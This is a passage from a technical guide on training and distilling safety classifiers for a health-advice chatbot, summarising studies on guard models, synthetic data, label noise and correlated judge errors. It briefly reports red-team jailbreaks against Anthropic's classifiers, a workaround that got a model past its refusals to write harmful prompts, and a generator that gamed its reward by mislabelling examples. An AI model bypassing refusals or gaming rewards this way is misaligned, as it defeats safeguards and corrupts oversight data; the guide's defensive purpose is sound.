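In Granite Guardian, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations from 12.19 to zero, compared with 11.36 when the penalty was used. After ordinary fine-tuning, all of the model's outputs were incoherent or off-topic. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the model represented harm in a few directions, which training overwrote. Such a complete collapse after 190 small updates could also be the result of a failed training run, and the paper reports no repeat runs to rule this out.

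A bigger problem is that the test measured safety by counting refusals, although a guard's job is to label prompts. A guard that correctly answers "unsafe" hasn't refused anything. Before any fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 refused one prompt in 20, and the keyword search classed 90% of its outputs as ambiguous. Its refusals rose after the supposedly damaging training. The test also had no harmless prompts, so a guard that refused everything would have scored 100%.

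Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals on 20 test prompts to none is too large to be chance, but its recovery to 15 is consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The paper also doesn't report whether the test prompts were different from the harmful prompts used for the penalty.

Hossain and colleagues ran a larger test on WildGuard, using four collections of harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 17.1% after it and 3.6% with the penalty. This is better evidence that fine-tuning did harm and the penalty helped, though the test still treats a classifier like a chat model.

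The paper presents the Alpaca training as a stand-in for adapting a guard to a new domain, but Alpaca teaches a model to answer instructions, and a guard that learns to answer will stop giving verdicts. The health-advice team would instead train on replies, some of them dangerous, paired with verdicts in the guard's own format. The study doesn't show how much that would damage the guard. It does show that a small adapter and harmless data don't guarantee safety, so the team should rerun its full test on any guard it fine-tunes.

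### Losing the old categories

Fine-tuning on sensible data can still weaken abilities that the new examples don't cover. GLiNER2 could classify sentiment and the intent behind banking questions without any training on those tasks. Minko and colleagues report that after safety fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 86% to 74% on sentiment and from 70% to 59% on banking intent. A guard fine-tuned only on medical advice could similarly lose some of its ability to detect self-harm or threats, and a medical test set with no examples of either wouldn't reveal the loss.

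The usual way to keep a guard model from forgetting its old categories is to mix old data into the new. If the guard's original training set is public, as WildGuard's is, the team can add a sample from every old category to each epoch. Otherwise, it can run the original guard on varied texts and use the verdicts as labels, after removing obvious mistakes. The amount of old data needed depends on the model, so the team has to try a few proportions.

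It also needs a regression test, a fixed set of texts from every category that the team runs on each new version. Suppose the old guard catches 180 of 200 self-harm texts and the new one catches 170. The team should check which results changed. If the new guard misses 14 texts that the old one caught and catches 4 that the old one missed, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the loss is probably real. The team can then add self-harm examples and retrain.

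A simpler solution is to keep the old guard model for the old categories and use the new classifier only for medical advice. This requires a second pass over each reply, but with LoRA the two models can share one set of frozen weights.

### Learning the wrong clue

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't make a text harmful. GLiGuard flagged "I can also charge people for a newsletter?" as a non-violent crime, apparently because of the word "charge". It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Zaratiana and colleagues found some errors in the benchmark labels too, such as a "safe" label on "How much is a fatal dose?", which GLiGuard had flagged.

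If the classifier had learned a shortcut, the health-advice service's test would show good recall on typical dangerous replies, many false alarms on harmless replies that resemble them, and poor recall on replies that disguise the harm. Overall accuracy on a random split could still be very high.

The Qwen Team tried to prevent shortcuts with pairs of similar prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". That pair teaches the model to ignore "make", but it may also strengthen the link between "bomb" and harm. A health-advice pair should keep the same drug and similar wording, and change only the advice. For example, "You missed a warfarin tablet, so take two tomorrow" could be paired with "You missed a warfarin tablet, so don't take two tomorrow". Both replies contain "warfarin" and "take two", so the model can't use either to tell them apart. Since "don't" could become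 the next shortcut, other pairs need it in the dangerous reply, as in "You don't need to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain".

A classifier can also learn to rely on where a text came from. Chat models trained to be safe rarely write harmful replies, so the Qwen Team generated many of its unsafe examples with base models, which haven't had that training. If a team takes its dangerous replies from a base model and its harmless ones from real traffic, the classifier may learn to recognise the base model's style. To prevent this, the team should have the same model write both a dangerous and a harmless version of each reply. It should also test the classifier on dangerous replies that doctors wrote or found in real traffic, since a classifier that relies on style will miss many of those.

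## Distilling a larger model

A larger model can take over some of the doctors' work, such as labelling replies, explaining verdicts or writing examples. At two minutes per reply, the doctors would need about 3,300 hours to label 100,000 replies. In *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024), the GPU time to run Llama Guard 3 on a test set of roughly 1,800 conversations cost about eight cents. At that rate, labelling 100,000 replies would cost about $5. A frontier model that reasons about a long policy would cost more, though still far less than the doctors.

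### What a teacher can supply

| Training material | Example for a reply about a missed warfarin tablet | Access the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | "Dangerous" | Any interface that returns text |
| Soft label | A probability of 0.7 that the reply is dangerous | The model's weights, or an API that returns token probabilities |
| Written reasoning | "The reply advises a double dose, which raises the risk of bleeding" | Any interface that returns text, if the model will explain its verdict |
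| New examples | More replies about missed tablets, some safe and some dangerous | Any interface that returns text, if the model will write dangerous replies |

A team that gets only text from its teacher can estimate a soft label by asking the same question several times. The estimate is rough, because a teacher that answers "dangerous" 70% of the time will usually give that answer between four and nine times in ten runs. Repeated runs also help with a teacher that reasons before it answers. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the teacher writes it, so the probability it then assigns to "dangerous" is close to 0 or 1, even if another run would have ended differently.

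Some providers hide their models' internal reasoning, so the team has to ask for an explanation as part of the answer. Many providers also restrict training on their models' outputs, so the team should check the terms of use before labeling any data.

New examples of harmful text can be the hardest material to get, because chat models often refuse to write them. When Lee and colleagues asked a small Google model for harmful prompts, it produced them only 13% of the time. Their workaround for the refusals raised this to 97%.

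### The distillation loss

The standard loss has one term for the hard label y and another for the teacher's probability p. If the student's score is q, then

loss = λ · CE(y, q) + (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q)

KL(p ‖ q) = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

CE is the cross-entropy used in ordinary fine-tuning, with q as the model's score and no class weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's score equals the teacher's and grows as they move apart. The team chooses λ between 0 and 1, and Lee and colleagues used 0.5. (The cross-entropy printed in their paper lacks its minus sign, so copying it would train the student to be wrong.)

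The student produces its score q by applying the sigmoid function to a logit z. The gradient with respect to z is q − y for the cross-entropy term and q − p for the divergence term. Training moves z in the opposite direction to the gradient.

Suppose the student scores a reply at 0.8, the hard label is 1 and the teacher's probability is 0.7. The hard label gives a gradient of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which pushes the score up. The soft label gives 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1, which pushes it down. With λ at 0.5, the weighted sum is −0.05, so the score rises slightly.

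The gradient of the whole loss is q − [λy + (1 − λ)p], the same as if the model were trained on a single blended label, here 0.85. Any training program that accepts fractional labels can therefore do this kind of distillation.

Soft labels preserve the difference between scores of 0.51 and 0.99, which both become 1 as hard labels, but they don't always produce a better student. Lee and colleagues varied the temperature, which they divided the teacher's logits by before converting them to probabilities. A score of 0.7 becomes 0.60 at a temperature of 2 and approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. A temperature of zero, which is equivalent to hard labels, worked best, so they used it in all their experiments.

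Wulczyn and colleagues found the opposite with human annotators. This may be because the share of annotators who call a comment an attack measures real disagreement, while a guard model's score of 0.7 may only reflect poor calibration. The health-advice team can save the teacher's probabilities when labeling the replies, then train one student on these soft labels and another on hard labels.

### Labelling the team's own text

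The team should choose the teacher by running the candidates on its development set. For the health-advice service, the candidates might be a prompted frontier model, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral. Speed hardly matters, because the teacher labels each training reply once and isn't used in the running service. A model too slow to check a million replies a day may therefore be the best teacher.

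The next step is to collect unlabelled replies. A random sample would be a poor choice because dangerous replies are rare in it. A teacher with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have 8% precision on that sample, like the classifier in the earlier example, so 92% of its "dangerous" labels would be wrong. If one in ten of 100,000 replies were dangerous, the same teacher would give 9,000 correct "dangerous" labels and 900 wrong ones, so 9% would be wrong.

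Even if the team could find every dangerous reply, collecting 10,000 of them would take ten days of traffic. The team will probably have to combine real replies to questions about doses and drug combinations with generated ones. The training data must exclude replies to any question in the gold set or to a rewording of one.

The team then gives the teacher the policy, the user's question and the reply, and saves the verdict, its probability and any explanation. It should have the teacher label each reply several times, or have a second model label it too, and look for disagreements. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) had a trained guard classify each example in its training set four times. It was right all four times on 85% of them. A similar rate for the health-advice replies would leave up to 15,000 uncertain cases, which would take the doctors up to 500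 hours to read.

If the team dropped all the uncertain replies, the student would learn little about the policy's boundary. A better plan is for the doctors to label a few hundred of them, keep those in the training set, and correct the policy or the teacher's prompt if the same mistake recurs. The team can drop the rest or keep them with soft labels. Checking for disagreement won't catch errors that the teacher makes every time, and the student will learn those too.

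Training the student can reveal some bad labels, because mislabeled texts tend to keep a high loss. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) added a term to the loss that separated the examples into three groups, then removed the group with the highest losses. This raised a 300-million-parameter classifier's F1 from 82.9% to 86.7% on WildGuard's test set and from 49.2% to 58.9% on ToxicChat.

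The largest gain was on HarmBench, from 84.6% to 98.8%, but that test contained only harmful prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A correctly labelled example can also have a high loss because it is difficult, so the team should read a sample of the examples it plans to delete.

After training, the team runs the student and the teacher on the development set. If the teacher meets the target and the student doesn't, more text or a larger student may help. If both make the same mistakes, more labels from that teacher probably won't help, and the team needs a better teacher or more labels from the doctors.

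### Filling gaps with generated prompts

Lee and colleagues wanted a guard model small enough to run on a phone, so they distilled Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, into DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million. The harmful prompts in the existing training set, WildGuardMix, had too little variety, so the student model did worse on unfamiliar ones.

To add variety, they had a 2-billion-parameter model write 100,000 harmful prompts. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful reply to each one. The teacher then labelled each prompt on its own, with the refusal, and with the harmful reply. Adding the new prompts raised the number of clusters of similar prompts from 65 to 332.

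The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds. It is 100% if every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one.

| Test | Student without generated prompts | Student with generated prompts | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set (prompts) | 78.7% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 68.4% | 75.5% | 48.2% |
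| HarmBench (prompts with replies) | 88.1% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| WildGuardMix (prompts with replies) | 83.4% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Average | 79.6% | 83.6% | 77.2% |

Nearly all the improvement was on prompts. The generated data made almost no difference on the two tests that include replies, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to classify replies. Average F1 rose only slightly, from 72.7% to 73.6%.

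The student beat its teacher on average even without the generated prompts. It could do this because it was also trained on WildGuardMix's own labels, and because the teacher did so badly on ToxicChat. A student that also has labels from another source isn't limited to the teacher's accuracy.

The student's size affected F1 more than the generated prompts did. With the same training data, a 184-million-parameter DeBERTa scored 70.9% and a 71-million-parameter one scored 64.4%. A generative Qwen2 model with 494 million parameters scored 69.1%, below the smaller DeBERTa-large. Adding generated prompts kept helping up to 100,000, but the gains shrank, perhaps because many of the prompts were similar.

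ADRAG, a 2025 system with a 149-million-parameter student, adds retrieval: it looks up labelled examples similar to the incoming text and gives them to the student with the text. The operator can add new examples without retraining the student. In the health-advice service, a doctor who learnt of a newly discovered drug interaction could add a few examples that day, though the team would still have to test whether the student used them correctly.

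### Shrinking a guard to fit on a phone

Distillation can also recover quality lost when compressing a model. *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes reducing a 2.8-gigabyte model to 440 megabytes.

The researchers started from the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, removed the four of its 16 layers that changed their inputs least, and narrowed the rest. They then reduced the weights in the remaining layers to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. The program divides the weights into groups and picks a step size for each. If the largest weight in a group is 0.75, the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.3. The researchers applied this rounding during training so the model could adjust to it. The embedding table was less sensitive to rounding, so they rounded it after training.

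Llama 3.2 can output any of about 128,000 tokens, but a guard model needs only 20: "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and some punctuation. Deleting the output weights for the other tokens saved a further 131 megabytes.

Training the compressed model to match an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard's output for each token of the verdict gave an F1 1.3 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper names Llama Guard 2 as the teacher in one place and Llama Guard 3 in another.

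In English, the compressed model had an F1 of 90.4% and a false-positive rate of 8.4%. An uncompressed Llama Guard of the same generation, also based on Llama 3.2 1B, had an F1 of 89.9% and a false-positive rate of 9.0%. The 8-billion-parameter version did better on both measures, at 93.9% and 4.0%. On an Android phone, the compressed model took at most 2.5 seconds to produce its first token.

Results were worse in other languages. Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed model matched or beat the uncompressed model's F1 in five of eight languages, but their table shows only four. The compressed model's false-positive rate was higher in six languages and equal in the other two. In German, it rose from 6% to 13.5%. Even the English rate of 8.4% would mean about 84,000 false positives a day for the health-advice service if its harmless replies resembled the ones in this test. A team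 that compresses a classifier should therefore test it in every supported language and check the false-positive rate as well as F1.

### Training on written reasoning

A label marks a reply as dangerous but doesn't show whether the problem is the dose, the drug combination or a missing warning. Written reasoning can supply this detail. To learn from it, the student usually has to be a generative model, since an ordinary encoder can't learn to write explanations.

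For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected about 127,000 examples from existing safety datasets and gave each one to GPT-4o with its correct labels. GPT-4o then wrote about 461,000 reasoning steps leading to those labels. The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the steps and then the verdict.

The researchers then ran another round of training that focused on uncertain cases. They sampled several answers to each example and kept the examples that had both right and wrong answers. They then trained the model to make the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one, giving more weight to examples it usually got wrong.

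The largest model's average F1 on harmful prompts was 81.1%, compared with 78.0% for WildGuard and for GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step. Most of its lead over WildGuard came from ToxicChat, where it scored 78.8% and WildGuard 70.8%. Liu and colleagues had trained on ToxicChat's training data, so the choice of data may explain as much of the gain as the reasoning does. On OpenAI's moderation set, the model and WildGuard tied at about 72%.

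Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *THINKGUARD*. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard 3 on the BeaverTails dataset, one on the labels alone and the other, ThinkGuard, on the labels and explanations written by larger models.

| Test | F1, labels only | F1, labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| ToxicChat | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 75.6% | 75.4% |
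| WildGuardMix | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Average | 72.3% | 74.8% |

The explanations helped on two datasets the model hadn't trained on. On BeaverTails, F1 fell slightly, but accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.2%. The explanations may have made the model less dependent on features peculiar to BeaverTails.

ThinkGuard writes its verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the verdict at run time. Any improvement in the verdicts must come from training on the explanations. An operator can stop the model after the verdict to avoid the extra computation, or let it continue when a doctor wants to know why it flagged a reply.

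Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia found a similar effect in a guard that can give its verdict with or without reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Half the examples included the reasoning and half only the verdict, and a marker in the prompt selected the mode. Even when it gave only the verdict, this model had an average F1 of 84.7%, compared with 83.2% for a model trained only on labels.

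Reasoning at run time seems more useful when the policy changes. On two tests with unfamiliar policies, the model trained only on labels scored 84.5%, while one trained to reason on every example scored 87.8%. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, the scores were 83.1% and 83.4%, so the benefit may depend on the model.

Shorter reasoning made the guard faster but lost some of this advantage. With the original explanations, which averaged about 300 tokens, the guard took 171% longer per text than WildGuard. With one-sentence explanations of about 15 tokens, it took only 35% longer. The short explanations matched the original ones on the standard tests, with an F1 of 84.1%, but scored lower on the unfamiliar policies, at 85.4%. A health-advice classifier with one fixed policy would probably need no more than a sentence.

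#### How much data the reasoning saves

Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 examples with reasoning and another on the full training set of about 87,000 examples with only labels. The first had an F1 of 84.2% and the second 83.2%. They didn't train a label-only model on the same 5,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the apparent saving in data came from the reasoning. With labels alone, F1 might also have levelled off after a small number of examples.

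In their results for smaller sets, most of the apparent benefit of more examples came from longer training. F1 averaged 74.6% with 500 examples and 84.0% with 5,000. But they went through each set five times in batches of 32, so the smaller set produced about 78 updates and the larger one about 780. When they went through 500 examples 50 times, which also gives about 780 updates, F1 was 82.8%.

Wen and colleagues compared the two methods at several training-set sizes, and their results don't show that training on explanations reduces the number of examples needed. With 3,000 or 6,000 examples, ThinkGuard was only slightly ahead of the label-only model, and the gap became clearer only above 9,000. The health-advice team shouldn't cut its labelling budget on the assumption that explanations will make up for having fewer labels. It can easily run the missing experiment by training on 1,000 doctor-labelled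 replies with and without explanations.

If the team does this, it should give the teacher the doctors' labels and have it explain them. The team will also need to check the explanations. Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 of theirs and found repetition, needless length and references to the "correct" label, which the student wouldn't have at run time. They filtered out such text and had the teacher try again. A teacher given a wrong label may also produce a plausible argument for it, so the doctors should read some of the explanations for medical errors.

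### Writing examples from a policy

A team with a policy but few examples can have a model write the training set. Anthropic did this on a large scale for its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025 to stop people from extracting dangerous weapons information from Claude.

The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describes forbidden and permitted content in plain language. A language model expanded these descriptions into prompts and replies. Anthropic then varied the prompts and replies, for example by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and added harmless text to limit false alarms. It trained one classifier on prompts and another on replies. The reply classifier scores each reply as Claude writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

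Anthropic invited outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make Claude answer every question on a forbidden list. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours testing an early version of its safety classifier without finding one, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be usable. A revised version reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In a public test in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

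Anthropic announced a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It scores replies together with the conversation, because an answer can look harmless by itself when the user has asked for it in code. It is also a cascade, in which a probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange and a larger classifier checks only the suspicious ones. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic and uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange.

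The reduction in false alarms matters as much as the red-team result. For a service with a million replies a day, a drop from 0.38% to 0.05% cuts false alarms from 3,800 a day to 500. But both results come from attacks and traffic on Claude, and the line between safe and harmful content is less clear in medical advice than in weapons information, so a classifier for the health-advice service might not match either result.

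Ilin and colleagues at Apple used a similar method for narrower topics, such as music requests that refer to self-harm. Experts listed the risks and wrote the first examples, including borderline ones. Language models expanded each risk into related ideas, put these into realistic requests, and varied the style. The researchers then filtered the results, partly by having another model check them.

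They also tried to generate examples that would be difficult for their classifier. They scored the existing training data with a small classifier and discarded the 20% with the highest losses as probable labelling errors. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining examples with above-average losses, used it to generate 10,000 more, and retrained the classifier on those.

This raised F1 on WildGuard's test set from 81.8% to 84.8%, but lowered it on ToxicChat from 68.6% to 57.2%. The area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat rose from 73.7% to 78.3%, so the classifier ranked the texts better than before, and a different threshold might have recovered the lost F1.

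The researchers then rewarded the generator for examples that gave the classifier a high loss. The easiest way to get this reward was to mislabel examples, such as by marking a safe text unsafe. After two rounds, the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 47.0%. A generator rewarded for high classifier loss needs an independent check on its labels, or it will fill the training set with errors.

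The health-advice team can control variety with a grid of 40 drug combinations, five kinds of mistake and five styles of reply, which has 1,000 cells. Twenty pairs per cell, each with a dangerous reply and a safe version, would give 40,000 replies. A different model from the one that wrote the replies should label them, and the team can discard any whose label differs from the one the team requested. The doctors would read a few replies for each kind of mistake.

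Such a set still contains only the mistakes that someone thought to list, so the doctors should keep looking for other kinds in real replies.

### Distilling a guard into the chat model

A team that runs its own chat model could also make it behave as if a guard were checking its replies. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm did this for phones that can't hold two models. They left the chat model's weights unchanged and trained a soft prompt, a sequence of about 100 learned vectors placed before the user's message.

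For each training prompt, the chat model wrote a reply and a guard estimated the probability that the reply was safe, so no human labels were necessary. Training adjusted the soft prompt to make the original reply likely when the guard considered it safe, and a standard refusal likely when it didn't.

The soft prompt added less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to compute for the larger models tested, whereas a separate guard roughly doubled both. It raised the share of replies that a larger guard judged safe by about 20% on a set of harmful requests and by a little over 5% on a collection of jailbreaks. The chat model also became worse at other tasks, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to 48.5%.

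This method could suit a phone app, but it doesn't give the health-advice service a classifier. The soft prompt produces no score, so the team has no threshold to adjust and no list of flagged replies for the doctors to check.

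## What a distilled classifier inherits from its teacher

A student learns its teacher's wrong labels as well as the right ones. Suppose the health-advice team's teacher has a recall of 74%, about what da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured for their teacher, and the student copies it perfectly. The student would score 100% on a test set labelled by the teacher but catch 74% of the dangerous replies in the doctors' gold set. In use, it would miss 260 of the 1,000 dangerous replies that the service sends each day.

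### Random mistakes and consistent ones

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from text to text, while systematic error distorts labels in a consistent direction, for example whenever a text is about a certain topic.

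A classifier that doesn't memorise individual texts learns roughly the average label for each kind of text. If a teacher misses a share m of the dangerous replies at random and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

average label of dangerous replies = 1 − m

average label of harmless replies = f

If the teacher misses 26% of harmful examples (m) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (f), its labels average 0.74 for harmful examples and 0.01 for harmless ones. A student that learns these averages as its scores can separate the two groups perfectly with a threshold of 0.5. With enough examples, a teacher with 74% recall could in principle produce a student with 100% recall.

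Now suppose the teacher misses only the dangerous replies about drug combinations, which make up 26% of all dangerous replies. Its recall is still 74%, but the average label for these replies is 0. The student gives them the same score as harmless replies, so lowering the threshold won't help, and more labels from this teacher will only make the student more confident that they are harmless.

Language models' mistakes seem to follow patterns. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), Llama 3 70B labeled a dataset of relationships between words. It tended to confuse related classes, whereas the errors that researchers usually inject to study label noise are random.

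In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), student classifiers reached 96.26% accuracy on a dataset of online products when trained on correct labels, but only 66.05% when trained on labels from a 3-billion-parameter model. Students trained on model-made labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew, as they would if the labels contained consistent errors. On a toxicity dataset they failed systematically on the rare classes, which is a concern for a service where only one reply in 1,000 is dangerous.

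### When a student beats its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student can correct its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors. Suppose the teacher sometimes misreads a dose in a long reply, and no feature distinguishes the replies it misreads. A student can't reproduce those mistakes without also getting similar replies wrong, so training favours the correct rule. But if the teacher labels everything written in slang as safe, the student can easily learn that rule.

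*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used artificial labels to test how errors in the labels affect a student. Some labels contained random errors, and others contained errors that the student could reproduce exactly. The pattern of the errors had a large effect on the student, independent of how many there were. In the paper's main experiments, the strongest students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did. This offers little reassurance for distillation, because a distilled classifier is usually much smaller than its teacher.

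A student can also gain recall by flagging more text. With the class weight of 8.6 from the self-harm example and a threshold of 0.5, the student flags any kind of text that the teacher labelled harmful more than about 10% of the time. It can then catch a kind of harm that the teacher usually misses, but it will raise more false alarms. This may be why one of the student models in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' study caught slightly more harmful prompts than its teacher while flagging about twice as many harmless ones.

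### Finding and correcting the copied mistakes

The team can detect copied mistakes by counting the misses that teacher and student share. On 200 dangerous replies in the gold set, a teacher with 74% recall misses 52. A student with the same recall, but mistakes unrelated to the teacher's, would miss about 14 of those 52. If the actual student misses 45 of them, it has probably learnt the teacher's blind spots, which the doctors can identify by sorting the shared misses by topic.

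Adding a few correct examples may not repair a blind spot. If the training set contains 500 dangerous replies about ibuprofen and warfarin that the teacher passed, and the doctors add 50 with the right label, only about 9% of these dangerous replies are labeled dangerous. The team needs to find every reply in the training set that mentions both drugs, then either have the doctors relabel those replies or remove them.

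Da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected for two known blind spots and found no measurable gain in F1, but they tested only one small student model. I would still make the corrections, because an average over seven categories can hide an improvement on one kind of text.

Another method gives less weight in training to the kinds of label that the teacher often gets wrong. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested it on finding names in text, where targeting specific kinds of error worked better than treating all errors alike. The kinds of error differed between labelling models, so a team using this method would need a small set of correct labels to measure its teacher's errors, and would have to measure again if it changed teachers.

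### Dialects and groups

A teacher can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about some people's writing. The best-known evidence comes from human labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used hate-speech datasets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

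More recent studies find similar problems in models that could serve as teachers or judges:

- Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score replies when developers train a chat model. Their accuracy at predicting human preferences was 4% lower on African American Language than on mainstream American English.
- *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion classifiers more often saw anger and disgust that weren't there in texts with many features of African American Vernacular English. Two GPT-based models missed joy in such texts 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English.
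- *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on prompts rewritten in several dialects. As a control, it added typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount. Typos barely affected detection, but dialect grammar shifted it substantially. Indian English was an exception, with almost no difference from the typos.

The typo control matters because a filter might do worse on any unusual text. The emotion results are weaker evidence about safety labels, although a teacher that wrongly labels a message as angry may also be more likely to label it as a threat.

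The health-advice classifier reads replies from a chat model that mostly writes standard English. But if it also reads the user's question, it could flag a harmless reply when the question is in one dialect and pass the same reply when the question is in another. To test for this, the team can ask speakers of a dialect to rewrite a set of questions, keep the replies unchanged, and compare the flags. Without such pairs, the team would need about 2,300 harmless replies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. The team should also compare languages this way, since compressing Llama Guard more than doubled its false-positive rate in German.

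If the rates differ, the team can add both versions of each question to the training set with the doctors' label. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* reports that dialect-aware fine-tuning improved fairness on dialect-rich texts without causing major errors on others. Giving the teacher the likely dialect takes less work, but what worked on human annotators may not work on a model, so the team should first test it on a few hundred replies that the doctors have labelled.

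### Harm that the teacher won't write

When a language model writes the student's training examples, they may not include the worst cases. The model may refuse to write them, a problem Lee and colleagues had to work around, or it may write a softened version. Asked for a reply that recommends a double dose of warfarin, it might write "You could take two, but check with your pharmacist first." If the team labels that as an ordinary dangerous reply, the student is trained on a borderline case and still has no example of the confident, unqualified advice that could do the most damage.

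*ToxiGAN* (2026), which describes a generator of toxic training text, reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reluctant or failed to write explicitly toxic content. It hypothesizes that this is why classifiers trained on these models' output were worse at detecting hate.

Even models that comply with requests for toxic text may write with too little variety. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025), a set of human-written toxic texts contained 390 different insults, more than any of the model-written sets. One Qwen model used the same swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice the count of the most common toxic term in the human data. A model trained on the human texts had an overall score of 0.481, and models trained on the synthetic texts scored lower, by as much as 0.159. These models rewrote toxic text politely instead of classifying it, but a classifier trained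 on such repetitive data would also have little chance to learn other swear words.

The model may refuse requests for wrong medical advice less often than requests for hate speech, since it can make advice wrong by changing a number. The team can check by counting the usable examples it gets for each combination of drugs and kind of mistake. If it asks for 20 replies for each and gets 20 for missed antihistamines but three for opioid overdoses, the doctors should write the missing ones or look for them in real traffic.

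They should also grade the dangerous replies in the gold set by severity. A student with 92% recall on moderate cases and 70% on the most severe probably has a gap in its training data, and this gap would not be visible in the overall recall.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the service's chat model, the teacher and the judge that scores the classifier all come from one model family, and all wrongly treat ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin. The chat model recommends the combination, the teacher labels the reply harmless, and the student learns to pass it. The judge then marks the student's answer correct, so the results don't reveal the error.

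The teacher's average recall understates the danger, because the dangerous replies that the service sends are the ones its chat model got wrong. A teacher with the same gaps in medical knowledge as the chat model will miss a larger share of these than of the dangerous replies written by doctors. A sign of these shared gaps is lower recall on dangerous replies from real traffic than on the doctors' examples.

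*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were considerably more likely to make the same mistakes. The same was true of more accurate models, even from different developers, so the team may not get independent judgments by choosing the two best models on the market.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on this. The errors of their ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They estimate that the ten judges provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives nearly the same answer:

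effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With n at 10 and r at 0.21, the result is 3.46. More judges with the same correlation would never raise it above about 4.8. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

Using a different kind of model doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with two "decision models" from different vendors. The language-model judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing doubtful cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little.

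A second teacher from another family is still worth having. If each teacher misses a share m of the dangerous replies and their misses have a correlation r, the share that both miss is

m² + r · m · (1 − m)

Two teachers with 74% recall each miss 260 of every 1,000 dangerous replies. Both miss the same reply in 68 cases if their misses are unrelated, 108 if the correlation is 0.21, and 183 if it is 0.6. If doctors review every reply on which the teachers disagree, they will find all the dangerous replies that only one teacher flagged, but none of those that both missed, so they also need to read a sample of the replies that both teachers passed.

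Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors the judges share. The team can use the doctors' development set for this. They can also use it to test whether the second teacher improves the student, by comparing a version trained on the first teacher's labels with one trained on the combined labels.

### Hidden traits

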